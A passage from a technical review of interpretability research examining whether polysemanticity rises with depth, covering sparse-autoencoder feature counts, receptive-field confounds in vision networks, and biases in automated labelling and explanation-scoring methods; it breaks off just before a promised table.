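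Greater error does not necessarily mean more superposition. If a token activates 60 features and the autoencoder can use only 32 entries, the reconstruction will be poor even if all 60 directions are perpendicular. Error at a fixed sparsity is therefore closer to a measure of how many features are active at once, while the number of effective features depends on how many different features the layer uses over a large body of text. An early layer could have features for a huge number of words and phrases but use only a few for each token, which would give a high F and a low error. This would fit the theory, but Bereska and colleagues found their highest count in the feed-forward outputs, whereas the errors are for the residual stream. The demands on the two may differ. Shi and colleagues explain that computing new features can require more width than storing them, at least for some families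 of simple logical tasks.

The same trade-off makes the profile of Pythia-70M harder to interpret. According to Lawson and colleagues, the autoencoders from Marks and colleagues have between 54 and 108 active entries per token. An autoencoder with more active entries can spread its activation more widely, which can produce a larger F. These differences in sparsity could explain part of the rise and fall between layers. A cleaner comparison would fix the sparsity at every layer or compare whole curves of error against sparsity. The Gemma Scope dictionaries make such comparisons possible in larger models.

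Lawson and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, and reported a sharp change in error between the autoencoders trained on layers 4 and 5. This is near the end of the first quarter of the network, where Gurnee and colleagues place the change in superposition. The match may be a coincidence, since the change in error was measured in the residual stream and in only one model.

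### Do features persist from layer to layer?

If later layers kept the features of earlier ones and added their own, the residual stream should become more crowded with depth. Autoencoders trained separately on each layer cannot show whether this happens, because nothing links the entries in one dictionary to those in another. Lawson and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream of all layers, treating each layer's activation vector as a separate training example. They expected an entry to switch on at some layer for a given token and stay on.

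Over 10 million tokens, most entries were active at several layers. On a single prompt, however, most were active at only one layer, and that layer could change from one token to the next. Lawson and colleagues measured this spread by the variance of the layer number at which an entry is active. In a 12-layer model whose activity is spread evenly over layers 0 to 11, the total variance is 11.9. An entry that is active only at layer 3 for half of its tokens and only at layer 8 for the rest has a variance of 6.25, or 52% of the total, although its variance for any single token is zero.

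In eight language models, the average entry's variance over all tokens was between 54% and 88% of the total, while the variance for a single token was about 1% to 10% of that entry's variance. So the layers share many directions but use them on different tokens, and a feature cannot always be assigned to one depth. Llama 3.2 3B had a larger share of entries active only at the first layer than the other models did, which suggests that this layer has many features of its own.

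This evidence about persistence has limits. The autoencoder keeps only the 32 strongest entries for each activation vector, so a feature could remain in the residual stream and still drop out of the code because later layers added stronger ones. The dictionary could also contain a separate copy of a feature for each layer, which would make persistent features look temporary. Lawson and colleagues checked for such copies and found few pairs of entries with very similar directions.

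The shared dictionary shows that adding up the layers' separate feature counts would overstate the total. Its 32,768 entries, used for all layers, left between 6.9% and 13.7% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, nearly as little as the separate dictionaries in the table. But a dictionary made for one layer does badly on other layers. The one for layer 0 left 38% of the variance unexplained at layer 1 and 68% at layer 4. The representation therefore changes substantially with depth, even though one set of directions can describe all the layers.

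### Polysemanticity in autoencoder features

All counts of this kind assume that dictionary entries are monosemantic. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, tested this assumption on more than 600 autoencoders and found that it fails most often for the most dominant entries, those with the largest share of the total activation on an input, averaged over inputs. A language model wrote a short explanation of each sampled entry, then used it to rank three new examples by how strongly they would activate the entry. Guessing would give the right order one time in six.

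The rankings were 61.8% correct for entries in the most dominant quarter of a dictionary and 64.1% correct for the rest. The difference is small, and 35% of the autoencoders did not show it. The ranking test may also penalise entries that are merely hard to describe. However, Zhang and Wang found the same pattern without using a language model as judge. In 71 of 105 autoencoders trained on artificial data with 128 known concepts, the dominant entries were significantly less specific to a single concept.

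Dominant entries were also more likely to be near-duplicates. In a typical autoencoder, an entry in the top quarter had 1.64 times as many close matches in output direction as the average active entry. In one autoencoder for Pythia-160M, an entry that fires on "the" and another that fires on possessives such as "whose" had similar output directions (cosine 0.74). They rarely fired together, but adding either direction to the activations made the model more likely to produce the target word "aim". Counting them as two features may therefore overstate how many features the layer represents.

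Both problems affect the number of effective features, F, because F gives the most weight to the entries with the largest shares. A polysemantic entry counts several features as one, while duplicate entries count one feature several times. In the example with four entries, splitting A into two equal halves would raise F from 3.36 to 4.76, although the layer had not changed. Shi and colleagues also report that autoencoders whose directions barely move from their random starting point score close to fully trained ones on several tests. If any of these faults is more common at some depths than at others, it could by itself make F change with depth.

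Zhang and Wang's main results cannot show whether entanglement rises with depth. They group the scores by model, type of autoencoder and dictionary size, and many of the autoencoders come from a single middle layer, such as layer 12 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B. One set of 96 autoencoders covers all 12 layers of the small GPT-2 model, but the main scores average over its layers. Zhang and Wang do describe one depth trend from earlier work by Cunningham and colleagues, who found that automatic explanation scores for dictionary features fall in later layers. This seems to support the claim that entanglement rises with depth, but it could also mean that late features are more complex, or that they are better described by their effect on the model's output than by the inputs that activate them.

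## Is the trend produced by receptive-field size?

Receptive-field size could explain some of the reported depth trends in vision networks. In a convolutional network, an early unit's receptive field covers a few dozen pixels and that of a unit near the output can cover the whole image, so any comparison of early and late units also compares small and large fields. No published experiment appears to have separated the effects of depth and receptive-field size for polysemantic units.

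Larger receptive fields may only make units look more entangled. In most labelling methods, an observer sees the image regions that activate a unit, and larger regions contain more things. A unit that responds only to dog faces could seem to respond to dogs, lawns and fences if the crops include all three. Alternatively, larger fields may cause real entanglement, because a unit that receives input from more of the image has more features to combine. A unit with a 35-pixel field can hardly respond to whole cars in some photographs and whole cats in others, since neither usually fits in the field.

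In theory, larger receptive fields could either reduce or increase superposition. Suppose a feature has a 0.1% chance of appearing in any 16-pixel square of an image, independently of the other squares. A 35-pixel field covers about five squares and contains the feature about 0.5% of the time, while a field that covers a whole 224-pixel image contains it about 18% of the time. Features therefore become less rare as fields grow, which makes superposition less useful. But larger fields can also contain new kinds of features, such as whole objects and arrangements of parts, and a layer that represents more features needs more overlap between them.

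### How far a unit can see

Two numbers describe the field of a convolutional layer. The width r is the size in pixels of the region that can affect one unit, and the spacing j is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions in the layer. Both are 1 at the input. A layer with kernel size k and stride s (the number of positions its filter moves at each step) changes them as follows:

r_new = r_old + (k − 1)·j

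j_new = j·s

A filter of width k covers k neighbouring positions in the previous layer, spaced j input pixels apart, so it widens the receptive field by (k − 1)j pixels. A stride greater than 1 doesn't change its own layer's receptive field, but it increases j for every later layer.

The standard ResNet-50 starts with a 7×7 convolution of stride 2, which gives r = 1 + 6·1 = 7 and j = 2. A 3×3 pooling layer, also of stride 2, gives r = 7 + 2·2 = 11 and j = 4. After that, only the 3×3 convolutions increase r, because k − 1 is zero for a 1×1 convolution. The three in layer1 each add 2·4 = 8 pixels. In layer2, the first adds 8 pixels and doubles the spacing j to 8, so the other three add 16 each.

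| Stage | 3×3 convolutions | Pixels added | Field at the end | Spacing at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer1 | 3 | 8 + 8 + 8 | 35 | 4 |
| layer2 | 4 | 8 + 3·16 | 91 | 8 |
| layer3 | 6 | 16 + 5·32 | 267 | 16 |
| layer4 | 3 | 32 + 2·64 | 427 | 32 |

The network usually takes 224-pixel images, so the fields of the last two stages are wider than the image. Field size depends on where the strides are. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, list 483 pixels for a ResNet-50 with its strides at other points. They also note that when a network has several paths from input to output, as a ResNet does because of its skip connections, its receptive field is that of the path with the largest field. The shorter paths have much smaller fields.

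### How much of its field a unit uses

A pixel at the centre of a field can affect the unit through many chains of connections, while a pixel at the edge has very few. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the difference with gradients:

1. Run an image through the network and pick the unit at the centre of the layer.
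2. Set the gradient at that unit to 1 and at all other units to 0, and propagate it back to the pixels. Each pixel's gradient is the amount by which the unit's activation changes when the pixel changes slightly.
3. Repeat for many images and average, because the gradient depends on the input.

Positive and negative gradients can cancel in the average, so some researchers average absolute values and others keep only the positive gradients. The pixels with a non-negligible average make up the effective receptive field.

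We can calculate the size of the effective receptive field for a simple network of n convolutional layers with k×k kernels, equal weights and stride 1. Each layer spreads the backpropagated gradient over k positions along each axis, like another step in a random walk. After many layers, the gradient is close to a bell curve with standard deviation √(n(k² − 1)/12) along each axis. The theoretical field therefore grows in proportion to n, but the effective field grows only with √n. With 3×3 kernels, 20 layers have a theoretical field 41 pixels wide and an effective field about 15 pixels wide, counting two standard deviations on each side. With 80 layers, the theoretical field is 161 pixels wide and the effective field about 29.

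A layer with kernel width k and spacing j adds j²(k² − 1)/12 to the variance, so the same reasoning applies to ResNet-50. The effective widths at the ends of its four stages are about 25, 53, 131 and 204 pixels. By this estimate, most of the pixels in a 267-pixel crop for a layer3 unit have little influence on the unit.

The estimate ignores skip connections, which make the effective field smaller, and training, which can make it larger. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet to segment street scenes, and its theoretical field was 505 pixels wide. During training, the diameter of its effective field grew from about 100 to about 150 pixels, still less than a tenth of the theoretical area.

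Adding layers to a deep ResNet widens the theoretical field far more than the effective one. The two formulas above give theoretical fields of 971 pixels for ResNet-101 and 1,451 for ResNet-152. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) measured the effective fields on 1,024-pixel images. The central square that accounted for 20% of all pixel contributions covered 1.0% of the image in ResNet-101 and 1.1% in ResNet-152. However, the square that accounted for 99% of contributions grew from 23.4% of the image to 34.4%, so the outer part of the field did expand.

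Receptive-field sizes are hard to compare across studies because each study defines the field's edge differently. *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks* (2022) uses the width of the central window that contains half of the gradient, divided by the width of the input. For a study of depth, applying one such definition at every layer is enough.

Receptive-field maps also depend on the stimulus. Neurophysiologists often map the fields of visual neurons with bars of light, and *Mapping Visual Receptive Fields in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Fu, 2023) applied this method to AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. The maps became unreliable beyond the early to middle layers, because bars activate later units less strongly than natural images do.

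### What the observer sees

There are three common ways to display a unit's preferred inputs, and each one treats early and late layers differently.

Receptive-field size could explain some of the increase in the Polysemanticity Index that Gupta and Kumar found from layer3 to layer4 of ResNet-50. They cropped each image patch to the receptive-field size of its layer, so layer4 crops showed more of the image. If they used theoretical receptive fields, many crops ran past the edge of the image. The average crop would then cover about 70% of the image in layer3 and 99% in layer4, assuming that the strongest responses are spread evenly over the positions in a layer. The extra content could raise all three parts of the index, because full scenes are easier than partial ones for CLIP to group, match to a class and name. The index's three randomisations cannot rule this out, because none of them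 changes the crop size. But the effect may be small, since a crop covering 70% of the image usually still shows the main object.

Enlargement causes a different problem in early layers. Gupta and Kumar enlarged every crop to 224 pixels for CLIP, and their photographs had already been enlarged from 64 pixels. A 35-pixel crop for a unit in layer1 would contain about 10×10 original pixels, magnified 22 times. CLIP was trained mainly on ordinary photographs and is likely to give such blurred patches similar vectors whatever they contain. Early units would then appear to respond to a single thing. Gupta and Kumar's comparison avoids this problem because it covers only the last two stages, but the problem would arise if the index were extended to the whole network.

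Whole images have the opposite bias. A unit with a small field may respond to one corner of a photograph, and the observer must guess which one. In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025), the five images that most strongly activated one neuron were all indoor scenes. A language model that saw the full images described the neuron as responding to indoor settings or rooms. The study's standard method instead gives the language model images modulated by the neuron's activation, to show which parts the neuron responds to.

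We can estimate the size of this bias for the Machine Interpretability Score, which Zimmermann and colleagues calculated from whole images. Suppose every unit in a network responds to only one kind of thing, which fills the unit's receptive field and appears once in the image. Suppose also that matching content has a similarity of 0.7 and everything else 0.3, as in the earlier example, and that the similarity of two images is the average over their area. A unit with a 35-pixel field would then score about 0.51, barely above chance. A unit with a 91-pixel field would score 0.60, and one whose field covers the whole image would score 0.92. The score would therefore rise steeply with depth even though every unit is equally monosemantic.

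Real similarity models do not average over area so simply, and many early features, such as a colour or a texture, fill large parts of an image. This may be why the earliest layers score well in the sweep of 835 networks. But the example shows that growing receptive fields could produce some of the rise in interpretability over the rest of the network.

Activation masks darken or fade the parts of the image where the unit is inactive. This removes irrelevant background, but the area where a unit responds may be smaller than the area it uses. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, traced a ResNet-50 unit for long fur back to an earlier unit for grass, and concluded that the later unit responds to long-furred animals on green grass. A tight mask around the animal would hide the grass and make the unit look simpler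 than it is. Late units combine more context, so masks are likely to understate their complexity most.

Dreyer and colleagues calculate how much each pixel contributed to the unit's activation and crop the image to the region where the contribution exceeds 1% of the maximum. People also see a semi-transparent mask over the less relevant parts, but the image encoder does not, because masked images may be unlike anything in its training data. This method could reduce the bias between layers, but they scored interpretability only in the layer before the output, so their results don't show how it changes with depth. For vision transformers, they had to use enlarged activation maps instead of contribution maps. Part of the lower clarity they report for transformer units could therefore come from the cropping, since background in the examples lowers the clarity score.

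| Display | Early units | Late units | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop to the theoretical field, then enlarge | Tiny, blurred patches | Most or all of the image | Late units look more mixed |
| Whole image | Mostly irrelevant content, unless the feature fills the image | Mostly relevant content | Early units look more mixed |
| Activation mask | Little is hidden that the unit uses | Context that the unit uses may be hidden | Late units look simpler |

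The Polysemanticity Index uses crops and the sweep of 835 networks used whole images, and in both cases the depth trend matches the bias of the display. This does not prove that either result is an artefact, but neither is good evidence about the effect of depth alone.

### Networks with limited fields

Researchers can test whether receptive-field size has an effect by building deep networks with small receptive fields. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, modified ResNet-50 so that each final feature depends only on a small patch of the image. The network, called BagNet, adds up the evidence from all patches and ignores their arrangement. With 33-pixel patches, the correct ImageNet class was among its top five predictions 87.6% of the time. With 17-pixel patches, it matched AlexNet's accuracy.

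The last features of the 33-pixel BagNet have receptive fields about as large as those of units at the end of layer1 in an ordinary ResNet-50, yet they support classification into 1,000 categories. Much of the abstraction that comes with depth therefore does not require large receptive fields. We can't determine from Brendel and Bethge's accuracy figures whether BagNet's late units are more or less polysemantic than those of ResNet-50.

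Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2022) varied field size more systematically in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*. They used five residual network designs that differed only in filter size, with theoretical fields of 11, 23, 47, 95 or 227 pixels in the last layer. They trained each design on human-drawn sketches, on photographs of animals and on ImageNet. Accuracy rose with field size and then levelled off, and the gain was largest for sketches, which have no texture. Even for sketches, gains were limited beyond 47 pixels, or about 4% of the image area.

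Larger filters also have more weights, which could explain the gain. Farahat and colleagues therefore widened the small-field networks until they had as many weights as the network with the 227-pixel field. Accuracy improved slightly but stayed well below that of the large-field network. They also added layers to trained networks. Layers with only 1×1 filters, which add depth without enlarging the field, helped only slightly, whereas layers that could combine neighbouring positions helped much more, especially on sketches.

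The experiment suggests that larger fields reduce category entanglement. Farahat and colleagues compared the 11-pixel and 227-pixel networks on ImageNet classes that depend on the arrangement of parts. The small-field network gave similar activations to jacamars, bee-eaters and hummingbirds, which have similar colours and local patterns. The large-field network separated such classes better. So even if larger fields make units more polysemantic, they make at least some categories less entangled.

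A network can also use only part of a large theoretical field. *Investigating the Visual Cues of CNNs for Vascular Segmentation* (2026) varied the kernel sizes of U-Nets, convolutional networks that label every pixel, for segmenting blood vessels in images. As kernels grew, the networks used a smaller share of the theoretical field. The equal-weight formula predicts a nearly constant share, because the theoretical and effective fields both grow roughly in proportion to kernel size. Training must therefore have concentrated the weights near the centre. A study that varies theoretical field size should also measure the effective field.

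### Vision transformers

In a vision transformer, attention layers can pass information between any two image patches. Every unit's theoretical receptive field is therefore the whole image from the first layer on, so growing theoretical fields cannot explain a trend with depth. They cannot explain the depth profile of Pythia-70M either, because any layer of a language model can read all earlier tokens.

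Effective receptive fields can still change. *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* (2023) finds that units respond mostly to their own patch and only slightly to others. Larger models had wider effective fields after training, but not before. *Building Vision Models upon Heat Conduction* (2024) calls the effective field of DeiT, another vision transformer, global and those of ResNet and ConvNeXt local. Both papers' descriptions of vision transformers can be true if distant patches have a weak influence.

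*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) measured effective receptive fields at every layer of transformers trained on simulated retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that spreads across the retina before birth. The fields grew from layer to layer in trained models but were about the same size at every layer in untrained ones.

In the sweep of 835 networks, larger theoretical receptive fields cannot explain why interpretability rises across the layer normalisation layers of standard vision transformers. Receptive-field size could still contribute to the rise if effective fields grow with depth, because a whole-image display would then contain more irrelevant content for early units than for late ones.

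### An experiment that separates depth from field size

A clean experiment would have three parts:

1. Vary depth at a fixed field size. After a certain layer, the network uses only 1×1 filters, so that all later units see the same number of pixels. If units still become more polysemantic, growth in the theoretical field is not the reason.
2. Vary field size at a fixed depth. Networks with the same layers and channels but different filter sizes are compared at the same layer. If units with larger fields are more polysemantic, field size has an effect of its own.
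3. Use identical crops. The observer sees a window of the same size around every unit's strongest response, at least as wide as the largest field in the comparison.

The third part is practical only when receptive fields are small. In an ordinary ResNet-50, a common crop would have to be the whole image. If no receptive field is wider than 47 pixels, a 47-pixel crop contains everything any unit could have used.

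Farahat and colleagues already have networks that could separate the effects of depth and field size. Their 23-pixel network reaches its full field size in the third of its ten residual units (blocks of layers), so its last eight blocks differ in depth but not in theoretical field size. Their five networks can also be used to compare field sizes at a fixed depth. However, the researchers measured accuracy and the similarity of whole-layer activations, and nobody seems to have scored the individual units of such networks for polysemanticity. Lee and colleagues' method could be used for the scoring, but field size would still need to be controlled separately.

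Holding the theoretical receptive field constant does not fully control which input influences a unit. In *Over-Parameterization and Generalization in Audio Classification* (2021), adding four blocks of 1×1 filters enlarged a network's effective field without changing its theoretical field. A 1×1 filter cannot bring in new input, but it can change how strongly the network uses the input it already has. An experiment at a fixed theoretical field size would therefore have to measure the effective field at each layer and report polysemanticity against both the theoretical and effective fields.

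Matching the networks is also harder for this question than for accuracy. Farahat and colleagues equalised the number of weights by adding channels, but a wider layer has room for more features, which may reduce superposition. Networks with different filter sizes cannot match in both width and number of weights, so the experiment needs one version matched on each. Small-field networks are also less accurate, and in the sweep of 835 networks, less accurate ones tended to have more interpretable units.

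Researchers could run an easier test without new networks by scoring the same units of an existing ResNet-50 with crops of 91, 160 and 224 pixels. The units stay the same, so any change in their scores must come from the display. Researchers could also score random crops of each size, chosen regardless of unit activation, to find out how much apparent structure crop size alone creates.

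## Is the trend produced by the labelling method?

The labelling method probably produces some of the trend. Methods that match units to a fixed list of concepts tend to favour late layers, because most of the labels are objects and scenes. Scores for explanations written by language models often fall with depth, but in small models they also fall when the network is randomly initialised. Two methods that give each unit several descriptions show no steady change with depth in the number or variety of concepts a unit responds to.

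### Fixed lists of concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treated every unit of an image classifier as a detector and asked which concept it detects best. They used Broden, a collection of images with labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels mark the exact pixels that belong to the concept. The procedure has four steps:

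1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image, and find the threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and keep the region above the threshold.
3. For each concept, divide the area where this region and the labelled region overlap by the area that either covers, summed over the images. The result is the intersection over union (IoU).
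4. Count the unit as a detector of the concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04. If several concepts pass, keep only the best.

A layer's score is the number of different concepts that its units detect.

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two convolutional layers, while most object and part detectors appeared in the fifth and last. This agrees with the standard account of abstraction, but the list of labels favours the late layers because 93% of it is objects, scenes and parts. It has no labels for edges or curves, so even a unit that detects curves cleanly fails the test.

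The cut-off adds a second bias by making common colours harder to detect than rare objects. A unit's highlighted region covers about 0.5% of the total image area. If an object covers 0.1% of that area, the unit passes when only about 5% of its region falls on the object. Each of the 11 colours covers 9% of the area on average, and at that size nearly three quarters of the region must match. A unit can't pass for a colour that covers more than 12.5%, because the IoU stays below the 0.04 cut-off even if the whole region matches. Bau and colleagues found that other cut-offs left the ranking of networks unchanged, but any single cut-off treats common and rare concepts differently.

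The 5% figure also shows why the method can't measure polysemanticity. A unit could count as a lamp detector even if most of its highlighted region falls on unrelated things, and step 4 discards any other concept that passes.

A check with human raters shows how much the list matters at each layer. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the unit's most activating regions highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of those regions. The last two columns of the table cover only units for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description.

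| Layer of AlexNet | Units with an agreed human description | Human descriptions that a second group accepted | Network Dissection labels that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 49% | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 64% | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 67% | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 76% | 91% | 71% |

The gap between human and automatic labels shrinks from 45 percentage points in the first layer to 20 in the last, so much of the apparent gain in the automatic labels comes from the list of available labels. But the human descriptions also improve with depth. Bau and colleagues suggest that people recognise and agree on objects more easily than on shapes and textures, so human labellers may favour late layers too. Human judgements don't always produce a trend, however. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found no substantial correlation between a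 layer's relative depth and the interpretability of its units in most of the networks it tested.

### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues also tested whether individual units are easier to label than arbitrary directions in activation space. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The rotated layer holds exactly the same information, as in the rotated two-neuron code, but the number of detected concepts fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses.

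A change in the number of detectors from one layer to the next could therefore reflect only a change in how well the features line up with the units. Training choices can also affect the number of detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations during training, reduced it considerably, and Bau and colleagues suspect that this is because it lets the network rotate its axes more freely.

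The count also depends on width. Tripling the last convolutional layer of a modified AlexNet to 768 units produced many more detectors, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts. AlexNet's first layer has only 96 units, so if more than 96 of the fifth layer's 256 units detected different concepts, the first layer could not match that count.

### Explanations by language models

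A language model can describe a unit without choosing from a list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this idea to all 307,200 feed-forward neurons of GPT-2 XL. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, describe the method. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron strongly, along with the activation of each token, and writes a short explanation. A second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, sees only the explanation and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations â and the true ones a over all tokens:

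r = Σ(a − ā)(â − m) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(â − m)²)

where ā and m are the averages of a and â. A perfect simulation scores 1 and an unrelated one about 0.

Polysemanticity lowers this score, but so does a vague explanation. Suppose a neuron has activation 1 on 10 of 1,000 tokens, five of them French words and five legal terms. If the explanation mentions only French and the simulator finds exactly the five French words, the score is 0.71. Now suppose a monosemantic neuron fires only on French legal terms, which account for 10 of the 40 French words in a sample of the same size. If the explanation is "French words", the simulator predicts activation on all 40 and the score is 0.49. The monosemantic neuron gets the lower score because its feature is harder to describe.

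Most neurons in GPT-2 XL scored poorly, and the scores fell with depth. About 1,000 neurons, or 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's summary of the work suggests that later layers may be harder to explain. The scores also depend on the basis. At layer 10, the average neuron scored 0.147, while directions that Bills and colleagues had optimised to be explainable averaged 0.718. The second figure is biased upwards because the optimisation used the score itself, but the layer evidently contained structure that its single neurons did not show.

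Later studies, mostly of sparse autoencoder features, found different depth profiles:

- *SAEExplainer* (2026) scored explanations at five relative depths of Gemma 2 9B. All three of its scores were highest at 30% and dipped at 50%. By 90%, the score for matching the text that activates a feature had recovered to above 80%, while the score for matching the feature's effect on the output had fallen to its lowest point.
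- *From Input to Output* (2026) compared layers 0, 18 and 24 of a language model. Explanations of what activates a feature were most reliable at layer 0. The link between a feature's activation and its effect on the output was clearest at layer 24.
- *CE-Bench* (2025) did without a simulator and measured how features respond to pairs of contrasting stories. Features from middle layers, such as 10 and 15, had the highest scores.

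Early, middle or late layers can score best, depending on the scoring method. Near the end of the network, scores based on what activates a feature diverge from scores based on its effect on the output, and many features there may matter mainly for choosing the next token. Researchers who look only at what activates a feature could mistake these features for entangled ones. A high score also doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) examined GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident explanations, and little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described.

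### Scores that ignore the explanation

Simulation takes a lot of compute, so many studies use a test called fuzzing, which takes less. A language model reads the explanation and passages with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. The marked tokens activate the feature in the positive examples but not in the negative ones.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) showed that the way researchers build the test can give away the answer. In the runs for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, negative examples had 3.6 marks on average and positive ones had 1.9. A rule that only counted the marks, and was given the number in the negatives, was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over positive and negative examples. The language models that read the explanations were right 83.8% of the time. A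 similar problem affects simulation. On 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, predicting a passage's true average activation for every token in it scored 0.288, while GPT-4's token-by-token simulations scored 0.160.

These cues could vary with depth, because the number of marks depends on how many tokens activate the feature. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, negative examples had 19.9 marks and positive ones 9.2. But Chen found that the language-model judges did not follow the counting cue, and that removing the cues from the marks did not change one judge's scores. The result is a good reason to distrust the absolute scores, but it doesn't show that any published ranking of features is wrong.

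### The random-weight control

If a method gives the same depth profile for a network that has learned nothing, the profile can't be evidence about learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this control on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream of five versions of each model:

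- the trained model;
- the model at initialisation, before any training;
- the trained model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but keeping the trained weights that convert tokens to vectors and back;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token gets a fresh random vector, so that the input carries no consistent information about words.

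Heap and colleagues trained one autoencoder for each layer of the smaller models, for every second layer of Pythia-1B and for every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B. Each autoencoder had 64 features per dimension of the model and kept 32 active per token. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation for each feature and judged it by fuzzing. They summarised the fuzzing results as an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance.

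In Pythia-6.9B, the trained and randomised models had overlapping curves of score against layer, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap narrowed as models grew. Scores fell with depth in the models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, and the randomised versions behaved much like the trained ones. Scores did not fall overall in Pythia-1B.

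A decline in explanation scores with depth, like the one Bills and colleagues found in GPT-2 XL, can therefore occur without any learning. Poorly trained autoencoders can also cause such a decline. When Heap and colleagues trained the autoencoders for Pythia-1B on 1 million tokens instead of 1 billion, the scores were slightly lower in the earliest layers and then dropped sharply with depth.

Random networks can have explainable features because they preserve the identity of the words. Each token has its own vector, and traces of it remain in the residual stream as random layers add their outputs. At layer 12 of the untrained Pythia-6.9B, for example, the top examples for one feature all contained the word "trainers". Random layers also preserve superposition. If the input is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly inactive features and the columns of D are their directions, then multiplying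 by a weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes only the features' directions. In toy experiments, a small random network even made its inputs look sparser. Part of the superposition in a trained model's layer may therefore come from the input vectors and the architecture.

One measurement did separate trained from random networks. For each feature, Heap and colleagues totalled the activation on each distinct token in its top examples and calculated the entropy of these totals, which is zero for a feature that fires on a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but was lower in the randomised models and showed no such rise. In random networks, features with higher entropy had lower explanation scores. The trained model also had high-entropy features with high scores, which fire on many different words that share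 a meaning.

This supports the view that abstraction grows with depth, at least in the Pythia models, although Heap and colleagues call the measure preliminary. It doesn't show whether features become more or less polysemantic, because a feature for a broad concept can have the same entropy as one for several unrelated words.

The control undermines any argument that uses average explanation scores alone to show that late layers are more entangled or that a dictionary has found learned features. Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models beyond what they find in random ones. The control doesn't affect evidence that never used these scores, such as Gurnee and colleagues' phrase neurons, or results that have their own untrained baseline, such as the rise in manifold capacity in image classifiers. An obvious next step would be to repeat Bereska and colleagues'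 count of effective features in Pythia-70M on the same model with random weights.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the dictionary instead of the model in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They froze parts of the autoencoder at their random starting values, or kept them close to those values, while the rest trained normally on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, three of four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them the most frequent ones. If abstract features are rarer, as the theory of superposition usually assumes, a dictionary would miss more of them in late layers.

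### Several descriptions per unit

A method that gives each unit one description can't show how many concepts the unit responds to. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, wrote five descriptions per feature, where a "feature" could be a neuron or an autoencoder entry:

1. Collect 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of the feature's activations, spread evenly over that range.
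2. Convert each excerpt to a vector with a text-embedding model and sort the vectors into five clusters.
3. Ask a language model to describe what the most activating excerpts in each cluster have in common.
4. Calculate the average similarity between the five descriptions. Low similarity means a polysemantic feature.

The study sampled about 20 features from each of three layers per model, using neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B and autoencoder features in GPT-2 small and Gemma 2. The similarity did not change consistently with depth and varied with the model and the type of feature. A separate score for description accuracy peaked in the middle layer in most models, but in Llama it increased in the late layer.

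Seven people rated how well the clusters belonged together for eight of the features, and their ratings broadly agreed with the automatic score. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, the human score was 0.40 and PRISM's was 0.38. Still, three layers and 20 features per layer are too few to rule out a modest trend. PRISM also clusters whole excerpts of up to 512 tokens, so an early neuron that fires on one word wherever it appears could get a separate cluster for each topic. The prompt highlights the activating tokens, but the descriptions might still differ more than the neuron's behaviour does.

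*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the number of concepts vary between neurons. GPT-4o writes broad explanations from the text that activates a neuron most, then splits them into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol # in comments". A clustering algorithm groups similar conditions, and the number of groups is the number of concepts. GPT-4o then refines a description of each group by repeatedly testing how well the description predicts the neuron's activations. The table gives the average number of concepts per neuron, for 200 neurons in each layer, with the final explanation score in brackets.

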